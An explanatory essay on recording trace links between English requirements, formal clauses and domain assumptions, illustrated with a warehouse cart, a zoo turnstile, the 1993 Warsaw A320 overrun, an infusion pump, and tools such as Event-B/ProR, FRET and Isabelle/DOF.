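# Traceability between informal requirements, formal specifications and stated assumptions

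## What is linked to what, and why would an auditor need the links?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form that a computer can check, that a system behaves as its specification demands. Engineers use it where testing would leave too much unexamined, such as in aircraft software, operating-system kernels and compilers, and some researchers now want to use it for AI systems. The proof cannot show that the formulas in the specification match what someone asked for in ordinary language, or that the assumptions about the physical world, such as how quickly a brake slows a wheel, are true. If either is wrong, the system can still do harm even though the proof is valid.

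Traceability means recording where each formula came from and what depends on it. An auditor, meaning anyone who must judge a system they did not build, needs these records because the formulas alone do not show what their writers meant or why they believed the assumptions.

### One rule and its formula

Take an imaginary driverless cart in a warehouse, under the rule "The cart must never injure a person." That is a *requirement*: a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what should be true in the world once the system is in use. Beside it an engineer writes a *formal clause*, one separately identifiable statement in a formal model or specification, which the cart's controller has to keep true at all times:

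*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

Here *v* is the cart's forward speed, *d* is the distance from its front bumper to the nearest person or object ahead, and *b* is the lowest rate at which the brakes slow it. The engineer states that *b* is 4 metres per second squared and that the person or object ahead does not move. Both statements are *domain assumptions*: they describe how the world behaves regardless of what the system does, and the safety argument relies on them.

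If the controller applies the brakes as soon as the two sides of the formula become equal, each metre the cart then travels reduces the right-hand side by 2*b* and *v*² by at least 2*b*. The inequality therefore still holds, and by the time *d* reaches zero, *v*² is at most zero, so the cart has stopped. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic, would accept this proof.

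The engineer's clause is narrower than the rule because it only covers people ahead of the cart. When the cart reverses with nobody ahead of it, *d* is large and the clause holds, even if the cart backs into someone standing behind it.

The cart could also drive forward on a wet floor, where the tyres grip only well enough to slow it by 2 metres per second squared. At 4 metres per second, with a person 2 metres away, the clause is exactly satisfied (16 on both sides). But the cart now needs 4 metres to stop, so it reaches the person at about 2.8 metres per second. Here the clause is adequate but the model of the physics is wrong. The checker accepts the same proof in both cases because its only inputs are formulas, which it can't compare with the English requirement or the actual floor.

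The first kind of failure also occurs in small programs. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement to sort a list, formalised as "the output is in increasing order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies that specification. In another example, the English requirement is "Removes the front element from the array", but the formal clause describes removing the last element, and the program still verifies. The test set contains 182 such mismatched pairs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass. The mismatches are deliberate and were required to verify, so this result doesn't estimate how often real specifications are wrong, but it does show that passing verification is no evidence that a specification matches its requirement.

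For the second kind, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proofs that a storage system keeps its data through a crash. Such a proof may assume that the disk makes data permanent whenever it receives a "flush" command, but the actual device may not. The paper names two gaps that a sound proof does not close. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what the recorded requirements contain, and the *model gap* is the difference between the modelled environment and the real one.

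### Verification and validation

A formal specification is a precise statement, in a language with a mathematical meaning, of what a system must do. The part that concerns the system's own behaviour at its interface with the world is the *machine specification*. In the framework that Pamela Zave developed with Michael Jackson, the machine specification and the domain assumptions must together ensure the requirement. *Intent Formalization* (2026) contrasts two ways of checking a program against a specification: tests, which cover finitely many inputs, and proofs, which cover all possible inputs. A proof gives more confidence that the program meets its specification, but any mistakes in the specification remain.

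Engineers call the two jobs *verification* and *validation*. In NASA's *IV&V Overview*, verification answers the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation answers "Are we building the right product?" Verification compares the product with its established requirements, while validation compares it with what the mission and the customer need. Proof is part of verification. Validation includes deciding whether a formula about forward speed adequately captures "must never injure a person" and, on a broad reading of the word, going into the warehouse to look at the floor.

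A recent mathematical proof required both verification and validation. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds. For verification, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. For validation, experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. The fourth ground connects the other three. The community put the vetted statement in a separate file, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Without this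 step, the checkers might have approved a valid proof of a different statement. The four criteria come from a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which explains how to read such claims and recommends extra tests when an AI wrote the code.

Mathematics is the easy case, though, because the Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on physical conditions such as whether a floor is wet. Krentsel and colleagues accept that both gaps can also close for a tightly bounded problem, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The requirement is one line of arithmetic, and the model covers every possible pair of inputs. But this holds only for the arithmetic, and both gaps can open again when the requirement includes the circuit's timing or its tolerance of heat.

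### Links in two directions

A *trace link* is a recorded connection between two items, such as a formal clause and the requirement or assumption it encodes. Traceability is bidirectional when an engineer can follow links forward from a requirement to the design, code and tests meant to fulfil it, and backward from a piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. In either direction, the engineer notices if there is nothing to find. NASA's *SWE-052*, a standing rule for the agency's software projects, requires managers to keep up to six kinds of link, depending on the class of software. These link higher-level requirements to software requirements, software requirements to hazards, design components, verifications and recorded faults, and design to code. None of the six connects to an assumption about the environment, though the links to hazards come close.

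In 1994 Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein divided traceability into two parts, before and after a requirement enters the requirements document. The later links connect the requirement to the design, code and tests made from it. The earlier links connect it to its sources, such as a user interview, the minutes of a meeting or a written decision. Researchers have given most of their attention to the later links, which join structured items. The earlier links have to join a requirement to notes and recordings, and many practitioners think them too much work. But these links also carry information about the world. Jarke (1998) points out that a change in technical assumptions, like a change in stakeholders' needs, may force people to reconsider whether a requirement is still relevant.

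A proof adds another step to trace, from the English requirement to the formal clause, and it is easy to overrate a link between the two. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a service that diagnoses medical images. Under one user requirement, the service must not return a diagnosis when image quality is outside the intended range. A tool can prove one of the more technical requirements, which is that a neural network's blur score stays above 0.35, the threshold above which the service abstains, for every image in a set of blurred images and any change of up to 8/255 to its pixels. No finite number of tests could establish this for the whole range of changes. However, the proof does not cover images that are sharp but unusable because they are too dark or show the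 wrong part of the body. Engineers write the links from user requirements to technical ones by hand, and the software's automatic checks on requirements "assess phrasing rather than meaning". A trace link therefore records a person's claim that two items correspond, and where to find each item. It is useful to an auditor because it puts the claim in one place, where someone else can dispute it.

### A case where everything rests on the model

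*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches to AI safety that rely heavily on a model that someone must be able to audit. Each approach has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, expressed in the terms of that model. The *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the cart, the world model would be the law of braking with its two assumptions, and the safety specification would be that the cart is at rest whenever *d* is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the designers' assumptions could be wrong, but reply that every strategy for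 safe AI relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They ask that the model, or its relevant aspects, be open to audit or to monitoring while the system runs. A model of human behaviour or of an economy would need much more elaborate records than a model of a brake, particularly if a machine had learned it from data.

### Wrong assumptions and missing ones

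An auditor of such a model has to look for both wrong and missing assumptions, and success at one task is little evidence of success at the other. A *wrong assumption* is a stated condition that is false in use, like the braking rate on the wet floor. A *missing assumption* is a condition that the safety argument depends on but nobody stated. For example, suppose the cart carries crates that nobody has strapped down. It brakes at the full 4 metres per second squared and stops short of the person, as proved, but the top crate slides off the front and breaks the person's foot. The argument from "the cart stops in time" to "nobody gets hurt" depended on the load staying in place, but the model has no symbol for the load.

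For the braking rate, a link shows the auditor where to look for evidence. It might lead from the figure of 4 to a brake test report that mentions new tyres and dry concrete. An auditor who knows that cleaners hose the floor every night would then see the error. The link doesn't detect the error itself, so an auditor who didn't know about the cleaning would read the same report and miss it. But the link puts the assumption next to its evidence, and the search is finite because there are only so many stated assumptions to check. A link that leads to no evidence is also useful, because it shows that the assumption may be unsupported.

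The crates offer no such starting point. No clause mentions them, so the auditor has no link to follow, nor even an empty cell in the table to show that a link is missing. The record can look complete, with every clause linked to a requirement and every assumption to a test report, and may wrongly reassure the auditor.

Links can offer an indirect clue here. Suppose the control program contains a line that lowers the top speed when the cart carries more than two crates, and the line traces back to no requirement. According to Westfall's *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability*, either such an orphan is needed and a requirement is missing, or somebody has added something that should not be there. NASA tells project teams to discuss every orphan and, if necessary, write down the missing source. In the warehouse, that discussion would probably lead to the programmer who once saw a crate slide.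 But the clue exists only if somebody already half knew about the danger and acted on it without telling anyone.

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires more than this. Its third criterion is that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. The verifier cannot check that nothing relevant is missing, because it works inside the model. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about software in general, that reasoning within a model cannot establish what the model leaves out. Reviewers with knowledge from outside the model therefore have to check for omissions.

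Do recorded links between clauses, requirements and assumptions help reviewers find wrong or missing assumptions in a world model? Almost nobody has audited a world model of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe, but engineers in aviation and other safety-critical fields have kept trace links and lists of assumptions for decades. Accidents in those fields, faults found in their verified software and a few controlled experiments are directly relevant to the question.

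## How are requirements separated from assumptions about the world?

Someone has to decide whether a formal clause states a requirement or a fact about the world before anyone can draw a useful trace link, and the wording often doesn't show which it is. "Nobody pushes the barrier while it is locked" might describe a steel bolt that already works, or it might be an instruction to an engineer to make it true. If there is no bolt and everyone on the project takes the sentence for a fact, nobody will build one.

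Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use two grammatical terms to separate requirements from domain assumptions. Assumptions are in the *indicative* mood, which states facts, and requirements are in the *optative* mood, which expresses wishes. Jackson and Zave mark the mood with a label (IND1, OPT1) rather than in the sentence itself, partly because a successful system makes its optative statements true, and rewriting them all in the indicative would be inconvenient. They call the computer and software to be built the *machine*, and the part of the world it acts on the *environment*.

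### The zoo turnstile

Their example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The hardware already exists, and the job is to write the software that controls it. A visitor puts in a coin and pushes the barrier to a halfway position. The barrier then turns by itself and moves the visitor inside. The five kinds of event are Coin, Push, Enter, and the Lock and Unlock signals that the software sends.

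Coin, Push, Lock and Unlock are *shared* events because the machine takes part in them. Enter is not shared, because the machine receives no signal when a visitor is inside. Of the shared events, visitors control Coin and Push, and the machine controls Lock and Unlock.

The zoo's first requirement is that entries never exceed payments. If *m* is the number of Enter events so far and *n* the number of Coin events, then *m* ≤ *n* at all times. A programmer can't implement this directly, since the software can neither observe an entry nor make anyone pay. Jackson and Zave give three rules that a machine specification must meet: it mentions only shared events and states, it constrains only those that the machine controls, and it never refers to the future.

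Two indicative statements bridge the gap. Push and Enter events alternate, starting with Push, and no Push can happen while the turnstile is locked. It follows from the first that entries never exceed pushes. If the software keeps the turnstile unlocked only while coins outnumber pushes, then by the second statement pushes never exceed coins, and so entries never exceed coins either. (This also needs the Lock signal to arrive before the next visitor can push, which is a further assumption about how long the barrier takes to come round.)

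The second statement applies only as long as Lock and Unlock signals alternate. Two Lock signals in a row might break the mechanism or have no effect. Jackson and Zave write of such cases, "We do not know, and therefore must not describe, what will happen". An auditor can learn from such a gap if someone has marked it as deliberate.

### Designations and definitions

Separating requirements from assumptions about the world depends on what formal terms such as "Push" mean. A *designation* gives an informal rule for recognising what a basic formal term refers to in the world. For example, Push(*e*) is true when, in event *e*, a visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position. A *definition* introduces a new term using terms that already have a meaning, so it is convenient but adds no information about the world.

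Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a warehouse system that designates stock movements, each of which adds or removes some number of widgets. It then defines the *expected* stock as the sum of all movements so far. The *actual* stock, meaning the number of widgets a person would count on the shelves, needs its own designation. Saying that the two are equal makes a domain assumption, namely that there is no theft or evaporation. If the engineer had used a single term, "stock", and defined it as the sum, that assumption would have gone unrecorded, and nobody would have decided to make it.

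Jackson gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of a missing designation. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator actually registered whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. In Jackson's view, the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut" made this mistake easy, and it contributed to the accident.

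Designations also help auditors notice false assumptions. Without them, a reader has to guess what each term means from the statements that contain it. When a statement looks false, the reader naturally revises the guess instead of challenging the statement, so a false assumption can survive a careful reading. A written rule for what a term means gives the reader something fixed to dispute, as a trace link does, though Jackson accepts that there will always be hard cases.

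### The entailment and the other checks

Write *W* for the domain assumptions, *S* for the machine specification and *R* for the requirement. The condition that ties them together is

*W*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* can be deduced from *W* and *S*. Jackson insists that this is an entailment and not merely the implication "if *W* and *S* then *R*", which could be one more claim about the environment. The deduction must go through with no knowledge of the environment beyond what *W* contains.

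That condition can expose some missing assumptions. Suppose *R* is that the warehouse cart injures nobody, and *S* and the braking assumptions together imply only that the cart stops before it reaches anyone ahead. The engineer cannot complete the deduction without adding "the cart injures only people it runs into". The unstrapped crates make this assumption false, but now that it is written down, an auditor who knows about the crates can reject it. This works only if *R* keeps its original subject. An engineer who replaces "injures nobody" with "stops in time" can complete the proof without stating the assumption.

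The entailment isn't enough, because contradictory premises entail everything. If *W* states both that pushes and entries alternate and that two pushes can come in a row, then both *R* and its negation follow. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* therefore includes consistency in the *satisfaction argument*, under which the requirement is satisfied if the machine meets its specification, the assumptions and domain properties hold, and all these statements are consistent with one another.

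Even consistency in this simple sense is too weak. Suppose the cart's engineer drops the assumption that people ahead stand still, and someone steps out half a metre in front of the cart while it is moving at 4 metres per second. Then *v*² is 16 and 2*bd* is 4, so the clause is false at once, however hard the cart brakes. Yet *W* and *S* are consistent, because both hold in any history where nobody steps out, and they still entail that the cart hits nobody ahead. They entail this only because *S* rules out pedestrian behaviour that the machine cannot control. The engineer has to show that the machine can obey *S* whatever the environment does within the limits of *W*.

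The remaining checks are informal. In *A roadmap of problem frames research*, Cox, Hall and Rapanotti (2005) restate the criteria from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Two of the criteria call for a "validated" requirement and "validated" descriptions of the world. Cox, Hall and Rapanotti take "validated" to mean informally checked, which they say is all that anyone can achieve for an informal world. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) phrases the same two checks as questions: did we discover all the relevant requirements, and did we discover all the relevant domain properties? Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to a password. The software relies on authorised people remembering their passwords and keeping them secret, which may be true in an office but false in a care home where residents share them. Moving the system to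 another building can therefore make *W* false without any change to the software or the proof.

If the requirement does not follow from the specification and the domain knowledge, an engineer can strengthen either of them or weaken the requirement, according to the course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023). Their example is a level crossing where the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification, to lower the gate when a train is 200 metres away, does not guarantee this until the engineer adds the assumptions that the gate closes within 10 seconds and that trains travel slower than 20 metres per second. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler also ask whether the two assumptions are reasonable, and whether cars already on the track have time to leave, which the requirement doesn't mention. Adding assumptions is the easiest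 of the three repairs because it takes only a line of text, and an auditor has good reason to look hardest at assumptions that somebody added to finish a proof.

### Two formal models

In 2000 Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave condensed the framework into a reference model with five parts. To *W*, *R* and *S* they added the program *P* and the programming platform *M* on which it runs. The work then splits into two proofs:

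*W* ∧ *S* ⇒ *R*  and  *M* ∧ *P* ⇒ *S*

Together these two implications give *W* ∧ *M* ∧ *P* ⇒ *R*. People who know about zoos or trains can work on the first implication, while programmers work on the second without knowing about either subject. The model also sorts every term by which side controls it and whether the other side can observe it, and *S* may use only terms that both sides can observe. Because plain consistency is too weak, the model requires a stronger condition, along the lines of the pedestrian example above.

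David Parnas and Jan Madey's *four-variable model* (1995) comes from control engineering and gives sensors and actuators a place of their own. The four variables are the monitored quantities *m* in the environment, such as the cart's true distance from a person; the inputs *i* that the software reads, such as a number from a range finder; the outputs *o* that it writes, such as a brake command; and the controlled quantities *c*, such as the force on the brake discs. Five relations connect them:

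| Relation | Connects | States |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | *m* and *c* | what nature allows |
| REQ | *m* and *c* | what the customer wants |
| IN | *m* and *i* | how the sensors behave |
| OUT | *o* and *c* | how the actuators behave |
| SOF | *i* and *o* | how the software behaves |

The software is acceptable if, for all values of *m*, *i*, *o* and *c*,

IN(*m*, *i*) ∧ SOF(*i*, *o*) ∧ OUT(*o*, *c*) ∧ NAT(*m*, *c*) ⇒ REQ(*m*, *c*)

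In the earlier notation, SOF is *S*, REQ is *R*, and NAT, IN and OUT together make up *W*. Auditors benefit because every sensor and actuator has its own line, which can have its own link to test evidence. As before, someone must also check that REQ never requires anything that NAT rules out.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing one of the pilots and a passenger. Courses on requirements often use a version of this accident. The form in Godfrey and colleagues' slides concerns reverse thrust, which redirects the engines' flow forwards to slow a plane on the ground and can be disastrous in the air:

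- *R*: the aircraft can engage reverse thrust if and only if it is moving on the runway.
- *W*1: it is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- *W*2: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- *S*: the software permits reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses.

By *S*, the software permits reverse thrust exactly when there are pulses. By *W*2, there are pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and by *W*1, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Together, these equivalences imply *R*.

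On a wet runway an aircraft can *aquaplane*, which means its tyres ride on a film of water. If the wheels slide without turning, *W*1 is false, because the aircraft is moving on the runway. The sensors correctly send no pulses and the software correctly refuses reverse thrust, so *W*2 and *S* are still true. *R* is false, and the pilot can't use reverse thrust to slow down. As with the cart on the wet floor, the proof remains valid.

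The actual braking logic was different. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives separate conditions for three devices. One of these is the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels.

| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | both main shock absorbers compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each |
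| Ground spoilers | both shock absorbers compressed, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes (primary mode) | wheel speed on both main landing gears above 0.8 *V*₀, a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

Elsewhere the report gives 72 knots as the threshold for the wheel brakes too. The two figures would agree if *V*₀ was 90 knots, but the report doesn't give the value of *V*₀.

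The reversers depended on both shock absorbers being compressed, not on the wheels turning. The bridging assumption was that an aircraft moving on the runway has both compressed. A light, lopsided touchdown was the first thing to falsify this. The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and came in about 20 knots fast, so the wings were still carrying much of the weight. The pilot banked to the right against a crosswind, and the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along a runway of 2,800. The recorders show the left gear making full contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then, though the crew had already pulled the reverser levers to full.

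The textbook assumption about wheels does matter elsewhere in the landing. During those nine seconds the aircraft was travelling at more than 150 knots over the ground. The spoilers would also have been released if the wheels on both sides had been turning at 72 knots, so by the report's account of the logic, the wheels on at least one side were turning more slowly than that. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The commission thought that aquaplaning had probably occurred from the start of the rollout, and that the high speed and wear on three of the four main tyres had contributed. It did not attribute the four-second delay to aquaplaning, although that would be a natural explanation.

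The false assumption may have made the difference between stopping on the runway and overrunning it. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, however, names the crew's decisions as the cause, since they landed with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit and could still have gone around for another attempt. It adds that design features which limited the use of the brakes also affected the crew's actions. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.9 metres per second squared between the left gear's contact and the end of the runway. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touch, it would have needed about 1,990 of the remaining 2,030 metres to stop. That margin is too small to establish whether the aircraft would have stopped in time without the nine-second delay.

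In *W*, the statement "Moving on the runway if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed" combines two assumptions. The first is that an aircraft with compressed shock absorbers is on the ground. It is needed to prevent reverse thrust in flight, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The second is that an aircraft on the ground has compressed shock absorbers. It is needed for the aircraft to stop, and it failed at Warsaw. Listing the two separately would help an auditor, because evidence for one gives little support to the other. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, which would remove the dependence on the second assumption by relying on pilots to use the override only on the ground.

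### Looking for ways an assumption could fail

The reference model gives an auditor no method for finding the false line. *The engineering roles of requirements and specification* objects that the model does not explain how its distinctions help to assure that a system is valid. *Obstacle analysis*, which van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier published in 2000, is a partial answer. An engineer negates a questionable statement and uses known properties of the domain to search for conditions that would make the negation true. The engineer then breaks those conditions down until the causes are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and serious each one is. If a cause is both likely and serious, the engineer changes the statement or adds a requirement to deal with it.

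Van Lamsweerde demonstrates this on a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to start. The argument relies on a chain of assumptions, including that the motor speeds up if and only if the driver presses the accelerator. The negation of this assumption includes the case where the motor speeds up although nobody has pressed the pedal. This is known to happen when the air conditioning starts, which is very likely on a hot day, and the handbrake would then release when the driver doesn't want to move. Possible repairs are to ignore rises in motor speed caused by the air conditioning or to give the driver a dedicated button.

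Applied to the Airbus, the method would start from "the aircraft is moving on the runway and at least one shock absorber is not compressed". It takes little imagination to get from there to a landing on one wheel in a crosswind, or one so fast that the wings still hold the aircraft up. That is hindsight, of course, and it does not show that engineers in the 1980s would have rated the combination as likely. The method has a more basic limit too. It works on statements that somebody has written down, and it finds only those causes that follow from properties somebody knows. The handbrake analysis succeeds because an engineer had recorded that air conditioning speeds up the motor, a fact that van Lamsweerde admits "seems totally unrelated to handbrake control". (Whether a list of assumptions can ever be complete is a question for later.)

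### Where does the machine end?

A common objection to the framework is that the line between *W* and *S* is a modelling choice, and this is largely true. One engineer may treat as a requirement what another treats as implementation, and a sensor could count as part of the machine or part of the world. Jackson grants that the terms are relative, since for the developers of an operating system's kernel, the other programs on the same computer belong to the environment. Van Lamsweerde adds that the boundary is rarely fixed when a project starts, and that choosing it is part of the work. Easterbrook goes further and argues that nobody can fully separate the problem from its solution in practice, because each attempt at a design changes what people want.

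Jackson and Zave reply that a project's designations settle what its requirements are about. The turnstile requirement, for example, could be about admitting visitors or about the zoo's profits, in which case the best advice might be to sell the land. If the designations include pushes, coins and entries, but no money beyond the coins, the requirement is about admitting visitors. The choice of designations may be arbitrary, but once it is written down, everyone is arguing about the same thing.

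Moving the boundary also does little to reduce what must be proved. If the cart's range finder belongs to the world, its accuracy is an assumption in *W* that needs evidence. If it belongs to the machine, *S* is stated in terms of true distances, and the machine's builder must show that the range finder measures them accurately. Godfrey and colleagues asked their students how to eliminate the assumption that drivers obey traffic lights. Steel walls could rise from the road on red, or the lights could control the cars by radio. The safety argument would then no longer depend on drivers' obedience, but it would still depend on the hardware and the power supply.

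In the four-variable model, whether an assumption about the world is written down can depend on which monitored quantity the engineer chooses. An engineer who chooses "the aircraft is on the runway" must state in IN that the shock-absorber switches detect this, and a reviewer can question that assumption, which failed at Warsaw. If the engineer instead chooses "the shock absorbers are compressed", IN is true, REQ requires the reversers to work exactly when the shock absorbers are compressed, and the assumption appears nowhere. Both models satisfy the correctness condition. The only protection is to state the requirement in terms of what the customer cares about, such as an aircraft that can stop, and a person has to read the designations to judge whether the engineer has done so.

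## How are links to formal clauses recorded and checked?

After separating its requirements from its assumptions, a project still has to record which formal clause belongs to which English sentence. The simplest trace link is a table row with an identifier for each end and a type that specifies how the two ends relate. Tools name the types differently, but four cover most of what an auditor needs. An *encodes* link joins a formal clause to the sentence it formalizes. A *refines* link joins a detailed statement to the broader one it helps achieve. An *assumes* link joins a statement to an assumption it relies on, and a *justifies* link joins evidence to the statement it supports.

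### Three sentences about an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. Suppose an imaginary project starts from three sentences:

- S-1 (requirement): The pump must never deliver more than the prescribed dose in any hour.
- S-2 (domain assumption): Each turn of the motor pushes at most 0.1 ml of the drug into the patient.
- S-3 (requirement): If something blocks the tube, a nurse must know within one minute.

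An engineer then writes four formal clauses. *D* is the prescribed dose in millilitres per hour, *v* is the volume delivered since the last full hour, and *n* is the number of motor turns since the last full hour.

- F-1: *v* ≤ *D*
- F-2: *v* ≤ 0.1*n*
- F-3: *n* ≤ 10*D*
- F-4: *D* ≤ 50

F-3 is the machine specification, because the software can count turns but can't measure millilitres. It implies that 0.1*n* ≤ *D*, and together with F-2 this gives F-1. The link table looks like this:

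| Link | From | Type | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 | F-1 | encodes | S-1 |
| L-2 | F-2 | encodes | S-2 |
| L-3 | F-3 | refines | F-1 |
| L-4 | F-3 | assumes | F-2 |
| L-5 | bench test report | justifies | S-2 |
| none | F-4 | | |
| none | | | S-3 |

Links are many-to-many. F-3 has two outgoing links and S-2 has two incoming ones, and in a larger project one sentence may need a dozen clauses.

A program can find both gaps in this table. F-4, the limit of 50 ml per hour, has no source. It might come from the motor's top speed, or a pharmacist might have set it. Someone should find out, because a faster motor would be a reason to raise the limit only if the limit came from the motor. S-3 has no clause because it is about what a nurse knows, which the model doesn't describe. Leaving that out of the model may be reasonable, but then the project needs another way to check S-3.

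Suppose the supplier changes the pump's cartridge so that a turn can push 0.12 ml, and an engineer corrects S-2. A tool that monitors both ends of each link marks L-2 and L-5 as *suspect*, meaning that someone must review them. The reviewer changes F-2 to *v* ≤ 0.12*n*, which makes L-4 suspect as well. The proof then fails because F-3 would allow the pump to deliver 1.2*D*, so the engineer has to tighten F-3. The tool responds only to edits, so if the hospital fits the new cartridges and nobody tells the engineer, no link becomes suspect and the pump can deliver 20% too much.

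### Tracing into Event-B models

*Event-B* is a formal method whose models consist of variables, events that change them, and invariants, statements that must stay true through every event. Engineers start with a small model and add detail in steps called refinements, proving at each step that the new model still behaves as the old one allowed. *An Approach of Requirements Tracing in Formal Refinement* (Jastram, Hallerstede and colleagues, 2010) gave preliminary results on tracing English requirements through these steps. *A Method and Tool for Tracing Requirements into Specifications* (Hallerstede, Jastram and Ladenberger, 2012) developed the approach further and demonstrated it on a lift. That paper started from the reference model that Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave published in 2000.

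Their most useful idea for an auditor is that a link has a direction, which differs for assumptions and requirements. A formal assumption may be weaker than its English sentence but never stronger, because the proof would then rely on something nobody granted. The reverse holds for a formal requirement, because proving a weaker one would establish less than the customer asked for. Equivalence is best in both cases.

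Both *encodes* links in the pump table break these rules. S-2 limits what each turn of the motor delivers, but F-2 limits the total volume, so it also implies that nothing flows while the motor stands still. If someone takes out the cartridge with the tube still attached, gravity can drain the drug into the patient, which makes F-2 false while S-2 remains true. F-1, the requirement's clause, is too weak because *v* restarts at every full hour. A fast enough motor could deliver the whole dose just before eleven o'clock and again just after it. A program that looks for gaps would not detect either error, because the proof is valid and both links are in place. A reviewer who knows the rules can check each link by asking whether an assumption's sentence could be true while its clause is false, or whether a requirement's clause could be true while its sentence is false.

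In the lift example, writing down the clauses exposed a mistake in the English. One sentence gives the lift *N* floors, but another numbers them from 0 to *N*, which makes *N* + 1. Hallerstede and colleagues took the lift from a published case study that already contained this contradiction. They corrected the English and kept a link of a further type, *evolves*, from the old version to the new one. Without links, an engineer could easily have corrected only the formula and left the English wrong. The standard Event-B proofs would not have caught the problem, because they rely on the fixed assumptions without checking that they are consistent, which requires a separate tool.

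Proof attempts can also produce clauses that lack a source. In a lift example from Hallerstede and colleagues, one requirement is that the door stays closed while the lift moves. The proof fails for the event that starts the lift until the engineer adds the condition "the door is closed" to that event. No English sentence stated this condition, so they add one to the specification and link it to both the condition and the requirement. Some sentences never get a formal clause. Hallerstede and colleagues formalise five of the example's eight requirements and domain properties. The other three involve timing, which basic Event-B can't express, so they argue for those in prose. For example, they derive the longest wait for the lift from the number of floors, the travel time between floors and the time the door stays open. The links record which statements the argument uses.

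Links are recorded in a tool called ProR. The user drags a formal clause onto a requirement to link them and puts square brackets around each technical term, which turns blue if the model declares it and red if it doesn't. When either end of a link changes, ProR shows a "suspect" icon, which the user can remove with a double-click without reading anything. According to the Event-B wiki's *ProR*, renaming the Event-B project destroys the links, and the user has to repair them by replacing the old name in a text editor. In one formula, the 2012 paper mistakenly links the clause about the closed door to the requirement about floor numbers, though the surrounding sentence names the right requirement.

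### Structured English and checked documents

With NASA's *Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool* (FRET), the engineer writes the requirement in a restricted English instead of writing a formula. The English has fixed fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response. Part of S-3 might become "if tube_blocked the pump shall within 5 seconds satisfy alarm_on". This sentence leaves the scope empty, so it applies for the whole run. Eight choices of scope, ten of timing and an optional condition make 160 templates. Each template yields a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things are true.

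The link from the restricted sentence to the formula then needs no review as long as the templates are right, and FRET's developers have tested them extensively. A person still has to translate the original sentence into the restricted one. "Within 5 seconds" only requires the alarm to be on at some moment in those five seconds, so a chirp lasting a tenth of a second would satisfy it. The restricted sentence also omits the nurse. It therefore refines S-3 rather than encoding it, and the argument connecting the two needs the further assumption that somebody who recognises the alarm is close enough to hear it.

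Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, keeps text and proofs in one document. An author can refer to a theorem or definition in an ordinary paragraph, and Isabelle checks that the target exists. Brucker, Ait-Sadoune and colleagues point out in *Using the Isabelle Ontology Framework* that Isabelle alone could not enforce the structure that certification documents need. Their extension, *Isabelle/DOF*, lets a project define the kinds of element a document may contain and the links allowed between them. In *Using Ontologies in Formal Developments Targeting Certification*, Brucker and Wolff (2019) used it to model much of CENELEC 50128, a European standard for railway software. Logical Hacking's source file *CENELEC_50126* defines one class of text for requirements and another, *hypothesis*, for assumptions taken from mathematics or physics. An auditor could therefore search for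 every hypothesis in the document, which is hard to do when assumptions are written in ordinary prose.

In such a document the pump's S-2 would be a hypothesis with a reference to F-2. If someone deleted F-2, Isabelle would report an error in the paragraph. But if someone changed 0.1 to 0.2 in the formula and kept its name, the reference would still work, and a reader would have to notice that the English and the formula disagree.

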